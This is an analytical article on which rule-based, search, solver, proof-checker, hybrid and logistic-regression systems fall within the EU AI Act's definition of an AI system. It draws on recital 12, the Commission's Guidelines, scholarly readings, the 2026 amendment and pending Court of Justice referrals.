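Parliament got a definition that names no technique and matches the OECD's. The Council got the requirement to infer and, in recital 12, the exclusion its members had wanted since 2021, which covers systems based on rules that come only from people. The same recital lists two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw their conclusions from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation" of a task. Encoded knowledge usually comes from people, so the list conflicts with the exclusion,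 and the Council's contradiction passed into the final law.

*What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) summarises the development as a move from a definition based on methods to a functional one, under the OECD's influence. That describes the article well, but the recital changed less, because it still names two of the three groups from 2021.

### The six test systems under each version

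No authority applied the drafts, so these entries are interpretations of their wording in light of the recitals. "Disputed" in the last row means the final text supports more than one answer.

| Version | Benefits engine | Expert system | Chess program | Solver / proof checker | Credit scorecard | Language model with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2018–2019 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes / unclear | Probably | Yes |
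| Commission, April 2021 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes / probably | Yes | Yes |
| Slovenian compromise, November 2021 | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably / unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Legal Affairs Committee draft, March 2022 | No | No | Unclear | Unclear / no | Yes | Yes |
| Council, December 2022 | No | Probably | Probably | Probably / unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes / unclear | Yes | Yes |
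| Final Act, 2024 | No | Probably | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

The language model with a proof checker qualifies under every version of the definition, because the language model alone is enough. Coverage of the chess program and the scorecard weakened the most between 2021 and 2024. Annex I covered both through group (c), and the Council's recitals still mentioned their methods, but recital 12 mentions neither search nor statistics. Their status now depends on what "infer" means. The expert system is more likely to qualify, since recital 12 still describes the kind of technique it uses.

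### The 2026 amendment

The EU could have cleared this up when it amended the Act in July 2026, but it left the definition of an AI system in Article 3, point (1), unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) made three changes to Article 3. It rewrote point (14), which defines a "safety component", and inserted points (14a) and (14b), which define small and medium-sized enterprises and slightly larger "small mid-cap" companies.

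The legislators changed the definition of a safety component in point (14) because they considered it unclear. They explain in recital 7 that the old wording did not let providers determine whether a system was a safety component, and so risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This affects which AI systems face heavy duties, but not which software is an AI system. The legislators gave no reason in the recitals for leaving point (1) unchanged, so its survival is weak evidence that they were satisfied with it, especially as they described the whole exercise as "targeted amendments".

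The amendment's new version of Article 10(6) is more informative about symbolic systems. The text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a non-profit's copy of the regulation, which gives 27 July 2026 as the date the regulation took effect. Article 10(6) limits the data requirements to testing data for high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". The 2024 Act already had such a rule. By renewing it, the legislators confirmed that software can be a high-risk AI system even if nobody trained it on data.

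## Which rule-based and search-based systems does the EU AI Act cover?

Software can be an AI system under the AI Act even if nobody trained it on data, but the legislators did not settle how much hand-written software counts. The main guidance is the European Commission's non-binding Guidelines on the definition, which it published in February 2025 and formally adopted in July. Only the Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively, and none of the three requests it has received directly concerns Article 3(1), which contains the definition.

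### Why inference decides most cases

The Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements. Villalobos-Quesada examined each one in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* and found that most exclude very little software.

| Element | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Nothing that runs on a computer |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Software that people operate entirely by hand |
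| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Nothing, because of the word "may" |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Almost nothing, since either kind is enough |
| "infers [...] how to generate outputs" | Disputed |
| Outputs "such as" predictions or decisions | Very little, since the list is open |
| "can influence" an environment | Very little, since potential influence is enough |

Villalobos-Quesada points out that spell checkers, tax calculators and appointment schedulers that run on hand-written rules meet the requirements on machines, objectives, outputs and influence. The benefits rule engine meets them too.

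Recital 12 defines autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". A program meets this condition if it produces its output by itself, even if a person types in the data. The Commission gives the example of an expert system that makes a recommendation from input a human has provided. A benefits engine that returns a decision after a clerk enters an applicant's age and income works in the same way.

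Villalobos-Quesada applied the seven elements to SPIDeRR, a questionnaire tool that estimates a person's probability of having a rheumatic disease. She doubted that it would have autonomy in use, because it runs only when someone asks it to. But the Commission's expert system also needs human input, so her doubt is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, treats autonomy as secondary because the Act's concept of it is closer to automation than to learning from experience.

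The remaining element is inference, which has two senses in recital 12: the process of obtaining outputs, and the ability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. The Commission links the first mainly to using the system and the second mainly to building it. The medical expert system obtains an output when it works out a diagnosis from its rules and a patient's findings. But engineers wrote those rules from what doctors told them, so no machine derived a model during construction.

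It is unclear whether a system must derive its own rules to count as AI under the Act. In paragraph 29 of the Guidelines, the Commission writes that "infers how" should be understood as referring to the building phase, which seems to exclude expert systems, because humans write their rules. Yet in paragraph 27 it sees no contradiction between the Act and the ISO/IEC standard, which counts drawing a conclusion from known facts and rules as inference. Paragraph 39 tries to reconcile the two positions by saying that expert systems "learn from knowledge" that humans have encoded, but people in the field don't normally call typing rules into a program learning. The Commission evidently wanted the definition to cover expert systems and stretched its account of the building phase to include them.

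### Two instructions in recital 12

Recital 12 contradicts itself by both excluding and including rules that doctors dictated. In the text on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, the definition excludes "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" but includes methods that "infer from encoded knowledge or symbolic representation" of a task.

One could avoid the contradiction by limiting the included approaches to those that produce new rules, such as inductive logic programming. Systems written entirely by hand would then not be AI. But this reading makes the words "encoded knowledge" almost redundant, because the recital already covers learning from data under machine learning.

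Because of the word "solely", the Act would cover an expert system that had learned some of its rules from patient records, but the word makes no difference to a typical expert system, in which people supplied every rule.

A better solution relies on another sentence in the recital, according to which inference "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Because of the "or", a system that reasons need not also learn. This supports the distinction that Boone's reading suggested for the Council's draft, where the definition covers reasoning from encoded knowledge but not mechanical execution. The definition's scope therefore depends heavily on the word "reasoning", which the legislators did not define.

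### What the Commission includes and excludes

In paragraph 39, the European Commission counts knowledge bases, deductive engines, symbolic reasoning, expert systems, and search and optimisation methods among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Its examples include older language software based on grammar rules and early expert systems that diagnose illness from a patient's symptoms. These expert systems are almost the same as the medical expert system among the six test systems.

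The Commission adds that these systems can reason by "sorting, searching, matching, chaining". Taken literally, that would include nearly all software, since spreadsheets sort data and databases match records against queries.

Paragraph 46, however, excludes both as "basic data processing". The Commission uses this term for software that follows instructions its programmers fixed in advance and uses no "AI techniques", which include machine learning and "logic-based inference". Its examples are a database query for customers who bought a certain product last month, standard spreadsheets, and a program that calculates an average from a survey.

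*The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?* (Rossi, Gennari and colleagues) argues that this is tautological, because it excludes from the definition of AI whatever doesn't use AI techniques, but that the examples still make the intended scope reasonably clear. The scope is clear for spreadsheets, but not for rule engines. When the benefits engine checks an applicant's age and income, it applies a fixed rule, and in doing so it deduces a result from that rule and two facts. The Commission excludes fixed rules and includes deduction, but doesn't explain how to tell them apart.

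Software that only describes data is also excluded under paragraph 47. For example, a sales dashboard shows totals and trends but doesn't recommend which products to promote. The exclusion doesn't apply to the benefits engine, because the engine produces a decision.

Paragraph 48 of the Guidelines includes the minimax chess program among the systems outside the definition. The Commission classes it as a "classical heuristic", a method that relies on experience to find an approximate solution when an exact one would take too long. In chess, the heuristic is the hand-written scoring of positions, which the program needs because it can't search to the end of most games. The Commission mentions that heuristic methods lack prior learning from data and may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn.

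These are poor reasons for excluding it. Expert systems don't learn from data either, and the Commission treats adaptiveness as optional in paragraph 23. Minimax is a search method, and paragraph 39 includes search methods. The description of heuristics also fits the medical expert system, since many of the rules doctors supply are rules of thumb from experience.

The category also produces odd results for very simple programs. A noughts-and-crosses program can search every possible game to the end, so it finds exact solutions without a heuristic. On a literal reading, paragraph 48 does not apply to it, even though it is far simpler than the chess program.

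The Commission's general reason for excluding borderline systems, given in paragraph 41, is their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". Rossi and colleagues think that adjusting output autonomously refers to self-learning and arguably suits machine learning better than logic-based approaches. If so, the Commission has turned adaptiveness, which the legislators made optional, into a requirement that no fixed set of rules can meet.

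The Commission returns to expert systems when it discusses outputs. In paragraph 55, it contrasts self-driving cars with non-AI systems that can't handle as much complexity, and mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". In paragraph 57, it describes "static, rule-based mechanisms" for making recommendations as non-AI. In paragraph 59, however, it says that AI systems can produce more nuanced outputs "by using expert-defined rules to make decisions".

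The word "certain" prevents a flat contradiction, since some medical expert systems could be AI and others not. But the Commission doesn't say what separates them. When the Guidelines first came out, Data Protection Report asked at what point an expert system would fall out of scope.

### Can the paragraphs be reconciled?

The table shows how each paragraph, taken on its own, applies to the three test systems that consist only of hand-written rules or search. A dash means the paragraph has little bearing on the system.

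| Paragraph | Benefits rule engine | Medical expert system | Minimax chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39, logic- and knowledge-based approaches | In, if simple matching is enough | In | In, as a search method |
| 41, limited capacity to adjust output | Out | Out, if "adjust" means learn | Out, if "adjust" means learn |
| 46, basic data processing | Out | In, if chaining rules is "logic-based inference" | Unclear |
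| 48, classical heuristics | – | Out, if doctors' rules of thumb are heuristics | Out |
| 55, "certain" non-AI expert systems | – | Some out | – |
| 59, expert-defined rules | Out, unless its reasoning is sophisticated | In | Probably in |

Most of the entries are consistent if the test is whether a program reaches its conclusion by combining pieces of encoded knowledge or by carrying out a procedure that someone fully specified. The medical expert system combines rules, whereas a database query only carries out a procedure. The test can also account for the non-AI expert systems in paragraph 55, because a manufacturer may call a device an "expert system" when it does little more than compare a reading with a limit.

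An example from Rossi and colleagues' paper on robotic prostheses also fits. One algorithm for an artificial leg detects contact with the ground when a signal rises above a threshold set by the user, and they place it outside the Act. But they describe all systems that run solely on experts' rules as outside, and a page later they give a controller with expert-written "if this, then that" rules as an example of a knowledge-based system. They are trying to clear up the contradiction in recital 12, but they repeat it because it is hard to avoid.

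Paragraph 48 doesn't fit the test, because a program that compares millions of positions to find a move does more to work out its answer than an engine that chains two rules. At best, one can treat the paragraph as a presumption. In paragraph 41, the Commission writes only that such systems "may" fall outside the definition, and in paragraph 48 it doesn't say outright that the chess program does. It also warns against applying the definition mechanically.

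Another possible test is age, since the Commission suggests in paragraph 42 that long-established use could indicate basic data processing. But this test can settle few cases, because the Commission counts "early generation" expert systems as AI, and they are among the oldest AI products.

### Narrower and wider readings

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists and lawyers before the Guidelines came out, reads the exclusion much more broadly. It concludes that the Act does not cover traditional rule-based systems that humans wrote, however complex the system or risky its use. The paper relies on the word "how" in Article 3(1), which it takes to mean that a system must infer a way of arriving at an output, not just the output itself.

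Hermanns and colleagues illustrate this with software that decides asylum claims. The software is AI if it learned its method of deciding from data, but not if it applies human-defined rules directly to each claim, even if it uses formal logic. A logic-based program could still qualify if it first inferred a method for deciding the claim and then applied that method. They doubt that such a program can exist, and the logicians they asked, an admittedly unrepresentative group, were also sceptical. They compare a purely logic-based system to a compiler, which can be extremely complex without inferring how to do its job.

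An automated planner may come close to the program that Hermanns and colleagues doubt. Given a goal, it works out a sequence of steps that nobody wrote down, and another program can then carry them out. But they could reply that the plan is only the output of a planner whose method its programmers fixed in advance.

The reading by Hermanns and colleagues has the advantage of giving the word "how" a function. They are also right that some narrow reading is necessary, because one could describe every program as inferring from a symbolic representation of a task. But their reading has a serious drawback, because if no purely logic-based system can qualify, the legislators put an empty category into recital 12. They seem to see this difficulty, since they allow in a footnote that expert systems might be an exception if they draw elaborate inferences from an extensive knowledge base. The Commission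 later included expert systems for medical diagnosis, so the two sides disagree less about those systems than their general statements suggest.

Poretschkin reaches a similar result by grading systems on how far data shape the way they turn inputs into outputs. At level 0, the bottom of his scale, human designers specify everything in advance, and he equates these systems with those that recital 12 excludes. The benefits engine belongs at level 0. However, he says the scale is for learning systems and does not address logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so it can't be used to exclude the medical expert system.

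Hermanns and colleagues also report the opposing view of the legal scholar Krönke, who considers it an open question whether the definition covers more complex rule-based systems, and from what level of complexity. He argues that it should, given the Act's purpose, because complex rules can create risks typical of AI, such as a lack of transparency. This argument has some force, since the Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and a person who loses a benefit may find a thousand interacting rules as hard to follow as a neural network. But the exclusion in recital 12 has no exception for risky or opaque software, and several governments had asked for that exclusion to keep their own rule-based systems outside the Act. Krönke's argument is better suited to settling borderline cases involving elaborate expert systems than to justifying the inclusion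 of every large rule engine.

Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and Meinel, who worked on the 2024 guide, returned to the question with others in 2026. Meinel and colleagues find that the phrase "infer how to generate outputs" remains vague and ambiguous when they apply it to real examples. They use COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that an offender will reoffend, to show that technically simple software can have high-risk results. They would test for "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity. This test would avoid arguments about how many rules make a system complex, but someone would have to decide how much control is too little. Controllability is also not among the current definition's seven elements, so the test is closer to a proposal for a new definition than to an interpretation of the current one.

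### Verdicts on the rule engine, the expert system and the chess program

The benefits rule engine is outside the definition because people defined all its rules and it applies them in a fixed way. Recital 12 and paragraph 46 both exclude such software. Only Krönke's reading might include it, and only if the rules were complex.

The classification of a larger benefits system is less certain. If an agency stores several hundred rules in a knowledge base and uses a general inference engine to determine which apply to a claimant, paragraph 39 covers the system almost word for word. Yet each claimant would get the same decision if the same rules were written as ordinary program code. The Commission may well accept this difference in classification, since it writes in paragraph 61 that classification should depend on a system's architecture as well as its functionality. The result is still uncomfortable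 because the claimant's position is identical in both cases.

The medical expert system is probably an AI system. The Commission uses nearly the same system as an example, the wording on encoded knowledge describes it well, and even Hermanns and colleagues allow that it could be one. The main argument against is the plain wording of the exclusion. The number of rules also matters. A program with only the two meningitis rules from the earlier example would look a lot like basic data processing, while one with hundreds of interacting rules would not, and nobody has set a threshold between them.

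The chess program is the hardest to classify because the Act and the Guidelines seem to conflict. There is a good case for including it under recital 12, since the board, the legal moves and the scoring are a "symbolic representation of the task", and the program works out a move that nobody specified. But paragraph 48 of the Guidelines is about exactly this program, and an authority that follows them will treat it as outside the Act. A developer can reasonably rely on that for now, though a court could disagree.

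A chess game would face few or no rules under the Act even if it counted as AI. But a program could use the same technique to assign pupils to schools, searching through possible allocations and scoring each one with a hand-written formula. Education is one of the fields with high-risk uses, so whether the program faced strict obligations would depend on whether "classical heuristics" count as AI.

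Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm commentary, suggests that the large grey area over which systems count as AI may not matter much in practice, because the Act's key duties apply to only a few categories of system. The sophisticated technology needed for heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI, and for other uses the classification makes largely no practical difference.

The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI include a system that analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefits, for how long and for how much, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. A simple rule engine can do all of this. An agency that uses machine learning for the job will have high-risk duties once they apply, but an agency that uses such a rule engine will not.

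Villalobos-Quesada reports that a Dutch NGO advises organisations to "err on the side of caution" when deciding whether the Act applies, and that her research group has seen overly cautious interpretations in practice. She worries that this caution puts unnecessary burdens on simple systems, and that authorities in different countries will disagree about which systems the Act covers. The Netherlands, for example, has published its own guidance.

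### Three requests from a court in Sofia

Before deciding a case, a national court can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria made all three requests so far that concern the AI Act's coverage of conventional software.

In the first case, the mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid phone bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees was an automated decision under Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Sofia court sent its questions to the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) on 25 November 2024.

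The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions. Seven cite the AI Act, and most of those are about Article 86. The court asks, for example, whether a judge may demand the source code and the algorithm behind the bills. Many of the other questions concern ordinary consumer law, such as whether compensation for ending a contract early may be based on the standard fee when the customer paid a promotional one.

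The Sofia court does not ask whether the billing software is an AI system, although Article 86 applies only if it is. In one question, the court refers to invoices generated by "artificial intelligence or another automated system", without distinguishing between the two. The billing software probably isn't an AI system, because software that applies a tariff to a customer's recorded usage follows fixed human-written rules, much as the benefits engine does.

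The outcome of this first request is unclear. The Sofia court made a second request in the same dispute on 18 July 2025, which suggests that the first had not given it a usable answer by then. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) nevertheless described the first request as still pending in May 2026.

On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice declared the second request manifestly inadmissible, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). A national court must explain why it needs an answer and how the EU rules relate to the national law in the case, and the Sofia court had not supplied enough information. The Court of Justice therefore did not interpret the AI Act.

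The remaining case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. An expert used software to prepare a report on which the Sofia court would base its judgment. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the software was not intended for the EU market, and the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge.

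Accounts differ on what the software computes. EU Law Radar mentions "actuarial arithmetic", meaning insurance calculations. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes software that automatically simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The MLex description is more specific and summarises an official statement, so it is probably correct.

A simulator that applies hand-coded equations of motion to an expert's data is unlikely to be an AI system under the Act. The European Commission's Guidelines exclude some physics simulations even when they use machine learning to run faster (paragraph 43).

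This case bears more directly on the definition of an AI system than the phone-bill case does. The first of its ten questions is whether a "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert write a report for a court. Only an AI system can be a high-risk AI system, so the Court of Justice could use the question to explain how inference differs from automated calculation.

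The Court of Justice has easier ways to answer. The relevant high-risk category covers AI used by or on behalf of a judicial authority to research facts and apply the law. EU Law Radar points out that an expert is not a judicial authority, so on a literal reading the answer is no. The Sofia court also asks whether it may raise questions about provisions that don't apply yet, and Smith thinks that neither this case nor the first Yettel request can succeed on Article 86 for now. Timing would be less of an obstacle for a question about Article 3(1), because the definition has applied since 2 February 2025. EU Law Radar still listed the DZI case as pending in August 2026.

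## Do solvers, proof checkers and hybrid systems count as AI in the EU?

Recital 12 and the Guidelines do not mention solvers, proof checkers or hybrid systems by name, so their status depends on wording written with other software in mind. A solver is probably an AI system, a proof checker on its own probably isn't, and a hybrid that contains a language model clearly is. The status of a credit scorecard depends largely on one badly written paragraph of the Guidelines.

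### Solvers

Suppose a city wants to assign 500 pupils to five schools so that no school is overfull, siblings stay together and nobody travels more than five kilometres. A programmer writes these conditions in a formal language, and a solver returns an allocation that meets all of them or shows that none exists.

The argument for calling the solver AI starts with Recital 12, which includes approaches that infer from a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved". A list of formal conditions is such a representation. The European Commission also names deductive engines, symbolic reasoning, and search and optimisation methods in paragraph 39 of its guidelines, and it accepts the ISO/IEC sense of inference, in which a system derives conclusions from known premises. A solver derives conclusions more strictly than a medical expert system, whose rules are usually but not always right.

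The July 2026 amendment adds some support in binding law for treating some symbolic systems as AI. It inserted a new Annex XIV, a list of codes that show which kinds of AI an independent testing body may assess. Code AIH 0101 covers AI systems based on symbolic AI, on expert and knowledge-based systems, or on search and optimisation. The code applies only to software that is already an AI system, so the annex doesn't establish which symbolic programs qualify. But legislators are unlikely to have created a code for an empty category, which counts against the view of Hermanns and colleagues that purely logic-based systems can probably never qualify. This is only modest evidence, because the Commission can withdraw a code without a new law.

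The argument against counting a solver as AI is that it follows a fixed, published algorithm. Its programmers specified every step, and no machine derived a model during development. The Commission ties "infers how" to the building phase in paragraph 29 and excludes software that follows "predefined, explicit instructions" in paragraph 46. Hermanns and colleagues would group the solver with the compiler, because people decided in advance what each symbol means and how the program may combine them.

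The solver's fixed algorithm is a weaker reason to exclude it than it seems, because a trained neural network also runs a fixed procedure, multiplying and adding the same stored numbers for every input. The network's numbers were learned from data, but recital 12 also covers systems that use encoded knowledge instead. In addition, nobody worked out the solver's allocation of the 500 pupils in advance.

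Many solvers do something that engineers call learning. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the combination of choices that caused the contradiction and records a new condition that rules that combination out. The new condition follows logically from the old ones, and the solver normally discards it at the end of the run. This slightly resembles the ability to "derive models or algorithms" that recital 12 describes, but given those limits, people who think that the program only executes instructions won't be persuaded otherwise.

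On balance, the solver should count as AI, because deduction from encoded premises is the most natural meaning of a logic-based approach. Paragraph 48, the main obstacle for the chess program, doesn't apply here, because this solver finds a valid allocation or proves that none exists, rather than approximating. The result is odd, because a program that allocated pupils by scoring possible allocations might fall outside the Act, while a solver doing the same job would not. A court could still follow Hermanns and colleagues. For many other uses of solvers, such as checking chip designs, whether they count as AI has little practical effect.

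### Proof checkers and formal verification

A solver searches for an answer, while a proof checker only tests one it is given. Counting the checker's verdict as reasoning because it is a conclusion from premises would mean that a spell checker that compares words with a list is reasoning too.

The comparison with a compiler applies almost literally to Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof language, and it checks proofs by type checking, the same kind of test that compilers for many languages use to confirm that each piece of code receives and returns the right kind of data. If compilers are outside the Act, as Hermanns and colleagues argue, Lean's proof checker is too. The checker also fits the Commission's description of basic data processing better than a solver does, because it follows a fixed test throughout.

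The Lean package that people install does more than check proofs, though. A small core does the checking, while other commands search for missing steps, which makes them modest solvers. If solvers use an AI technique, the full package contains one but the core does not, so whether Lean counts as AI may depend on which of the two is meant.

Engineers mostly use these tools on products that ship without them. If a solver proves that a hand-written controller never opens a train's doors while the train is moving, the controller is still conventional software, because people defined its rules and the solver changed none of them. The answer is less clear if the solver generates the rules from a specification, which is called program synthesis. Under paragraph 10 of the Guidelines, an element of the definition may be present in the building phase and absent in use. In program synthesis, a machine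 works out the rules by a logic-based approach during the building phase, and the finished controller only applies them.

Formal verification doesn't exempt a system from the Act. Reliability is not one of the seven elements of the definition, so a neural network that has been proved to meet a safety specification is still an AI system. The proof may, however, help the system's provider meet the Act's requirements.

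### A language model with a proof checker

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

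Claude and Alpöge found the proof, and Lean checked its steps. Claude easily meets the Act's definition because it learned from data and generates content, and adding a conventional checker doesn't change that. The finished proof is a text, so it is not a system. Someone who downloads it and runs the checker again isn't using AI, even though AI found much of the proof.

A proof checker can still be part of an AI system. Sun and colleagues report definitions of an AI system as one or more models together with data pipelines, user interfaces and other modules, or as an "interacting ensemble of interdependent components". Under these definitions, a company that sells Claude and Lean as one product sells one AI system, which includes Lean even though Lean is not AI by itself.

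The provider of a high-risk hybrid system has to meet the AI Act's requirements for the whole system. If a language model drafts decisions on welfare benefits and a hand-written checker tests each draft against the statute, the requirements cover the checker too. Article 25(4), which the European Union restated in July 2026, also requires anyone who supplies "tools, services, components" for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with its provider on the necessary information and technical access. Under the same amendment, breaches of this duty can lead to fines. A vendor of an ordinary solver could therefore acquire obligations under the Act through a customer's product. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and Lean has such a licence.

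### A five-level scale for learned systems

The language model settles this hybrid's status because training shaped almost everything the model does. Systems that learn only a few numbers are harder to classify. In June 2026 Poretschkin, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, published a scale for them. The scale uses the standard mathematical description of learning. A program receives examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), such as borrowers and whether they defaulted, and builds a function h that turns an input x into an output y. It searches among the functions its designers allow for one that fits the examples well and also works on new cases. A system's level on the scale depends on how much of h comes from the data and how much the designers fixed beforehand.

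| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hard-coded rules, simple averages |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression |
| 2 | A choice among options that people listed | Regression that selects its own input variables |
| 3a | A new, explicit structure | Decision trees, learned rules |
| 3b | A new structure that nobody can write out as rules | Classification by the most similar known cases |
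| 4 | The structure and the features it works with | Neural networks, language models |

At Level 1, the designers might choose the formula h(x) = ax² + bx + c. Training finds a, b and c, but the curve will be a parabola whatever the data. A decision-tree program at Level 3a itself determines which conditions to test, in what order, and where to place the limits.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is partly a matter of degree. If a program can split the range from 0 to 100 only at whole numbers, there are 99 places for a single cut and 4,851 ways to make two. Designers could list these options in advance, so the program is only choosing among them. With many cuts, there are so many combinations that the program effectively constructs the result from the data.

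Poretschkin considers Level 0 certainly outside the definition and Levels 3 and 4 inside it. The status of Levels 1 and 2 is open. A system with several parts takes the level of its highest-level part, so the language model with a proof checker is at Level 4.

The scale omits symbolic methods, and Poretschkin suggests extending it to them in future work. Someone who applied the current scale to a solver would probably choose Level 0, although recital 12 treats reasoning from encoded knowledge as a separate way to qualify as AI. The scale can therefore show that a hybrid's learned part is enough for it to qualify, but it can't settle whether a system with no learned part does.

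### Two credit scorecards

Poretschkin tested the scale by building two scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, which records whether each one fell at least 90 days behind on a payment. Both workflows left out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons and used 70% of the data for training.

Each scorecard first divides a fact such as monthly income into ranges, called bins. It then gives each bin a "weight of evidence":

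WoE = ln(share of all good borrowers in the bin) − ln(share of all defaulters in the bin).

In one preliminary version, the bin for monthly incomes between 2,692 and 4,000 contained about 13.3% of the good borrowers and 18.6% of the defaulters. Its weight was ln(0.133 / 0.186) ≈ −0.34, which is negative because this group was riskier than average. Logistic regression then sets how much each fact counts, and a final step rescales the results into points.

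In the semi-automated workflow, a decision-tree program chose the bins. It looked for the cut that best separated defaulters from the rest, using a measure of disorder called entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where p(y) is the proportion of people with outcome y. Take 100 borrowers, half of whom defaulted. With logarithms to base 2, their entropy is 1, the maximum. If a cut produces two groups of 50, with 10 defaulters in one and 40 in the other, the entropy of each group is about 0.72. The cut has gained 0.28, and the program keeps the cut that gains the most. It also had to follow human constraints, such as a minimum of 5% of borrowers in every bin.

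In the manual workflow, a person set the cuts after studying tables of default rates.

| | Semi-automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the bins? | A decision-tree program | A person |
| Who chose the facts to include? | A program, adding the most useful fact each time | A person, applying a cut-off for predictive value |
| How did the weights arise? | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
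| Ranking accuracy (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Level | 3a | 1 |

The two cards rank borrowers almost equally well. The sample table that opens the paper and the semi-automated card both give −3 points for a monthly income of 4,000 and −13 for one payment that was 30 to 59 days late, for a total of −16. The manual card gives −2 and −14, which also makes −16. Because 20 points double the odds of repayment, −16 points multiply those odds by 2^(−16/20), or about 0.57. Together, these two facts therefore affect the borrower equally under both cards, but if the legal boundary lies above Level 1, one card is AI and the other is not.

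An expert can also change a card's level by editing the bins after the program has run. Merging two neighbouring income bins that both give −3 points would leave the semi-automated card at Level 3a, but replacing all the program's cuts would remove what the data had contributed to the bins. Poretschkin concludes that an authority has to examine the whole workflow. An authority that looked only at the final regression would put the semi-automated card too low, and the binning program alone isn't an AI system because it only produces bins.

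Poretschkin's placement of the manual bins at Level 0 is doubtful. The person repeatedly adjusted the cuts to increase a statistical measure of predictive value, much as the decision tree does. For late payments, the person and the program arrived at identical bins. The scale shows who made the cuts, which may matter legally because recital 12 refers to rules from "natural persons", but it is a poorer guide to how much the data influenced the result.

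### Why logistic regression is still unsettled

Both cards would count as AI if fitting numbers in a fixed formula were enough for inference. The European Commission seems to address this in paragraph 42 of its Guidelines by excluding systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to "accelerate and approximate" what it calls "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods".

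Data Protection Report interprets this as explicitly excluding regression and points out that the exclusion could greatly affect credit risk and insurance underwriting. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant only tools that speed up the calculation of a regression, not the regression model itself. The grammar allows both readings. The second makes better technical sense, since logistic regression is a statistical model and optimisation is how a computer fits it. But as Poretschkin points out, regression models generally have nothing to do with improving or accelerating optimisation methods, so it is hard to see why the Commission mentioned them.

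The Commission's reasoning also conflicts with recital 12. The Commission writes that these models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'", whereas under the recital the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties adds that any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough under the recital. It also calls it "bizarre" to treat long use of a method as a sign that the method is basic.

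ICCL concludes that logistic regression is within the definition when it helps to make decisions about people. It relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts tuning a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models in an intelligent way". This argument is less convincing, because the Commission is discussing automatic adjustments, which a finished scorecard doesn't make. ICCL's appeal to recital 12 is stronger, since a regression learns its weights from data.

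Paragraph 49 is unlikely to exempt lenders' scorecards. It excludes systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can match, and the Commission's examples mostly predict an average. Villalobos-Quesada notes that the paragraph sets no threshold for performance, but the scorecards are well above any plausible one. A program that gave every borrower the average default rate, about 6.7% in Poretschkin's training data, could not tell good borrowers from bad ones, whereas the manual card ranks a good borrower above a bad one about 85% of the time.

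In November 2025, ECB Banking Supervision, the European Central Bank's arm for overseeing large banks, published a survey of AI use at 13 banks and warned that there was "no clarity yet" on logistic regression. In an opinion of 13 March, the European Central Bank (2026) then asked the legislators to expressly exclude linear and logistic regression for credit scoring from high-risk AI. It argued that people can fully explain such models through a small, stable set of parameters, and that banks already use them under close supervision. It accepted that a regression inside a more complex AI system should be assessed as part of that system.

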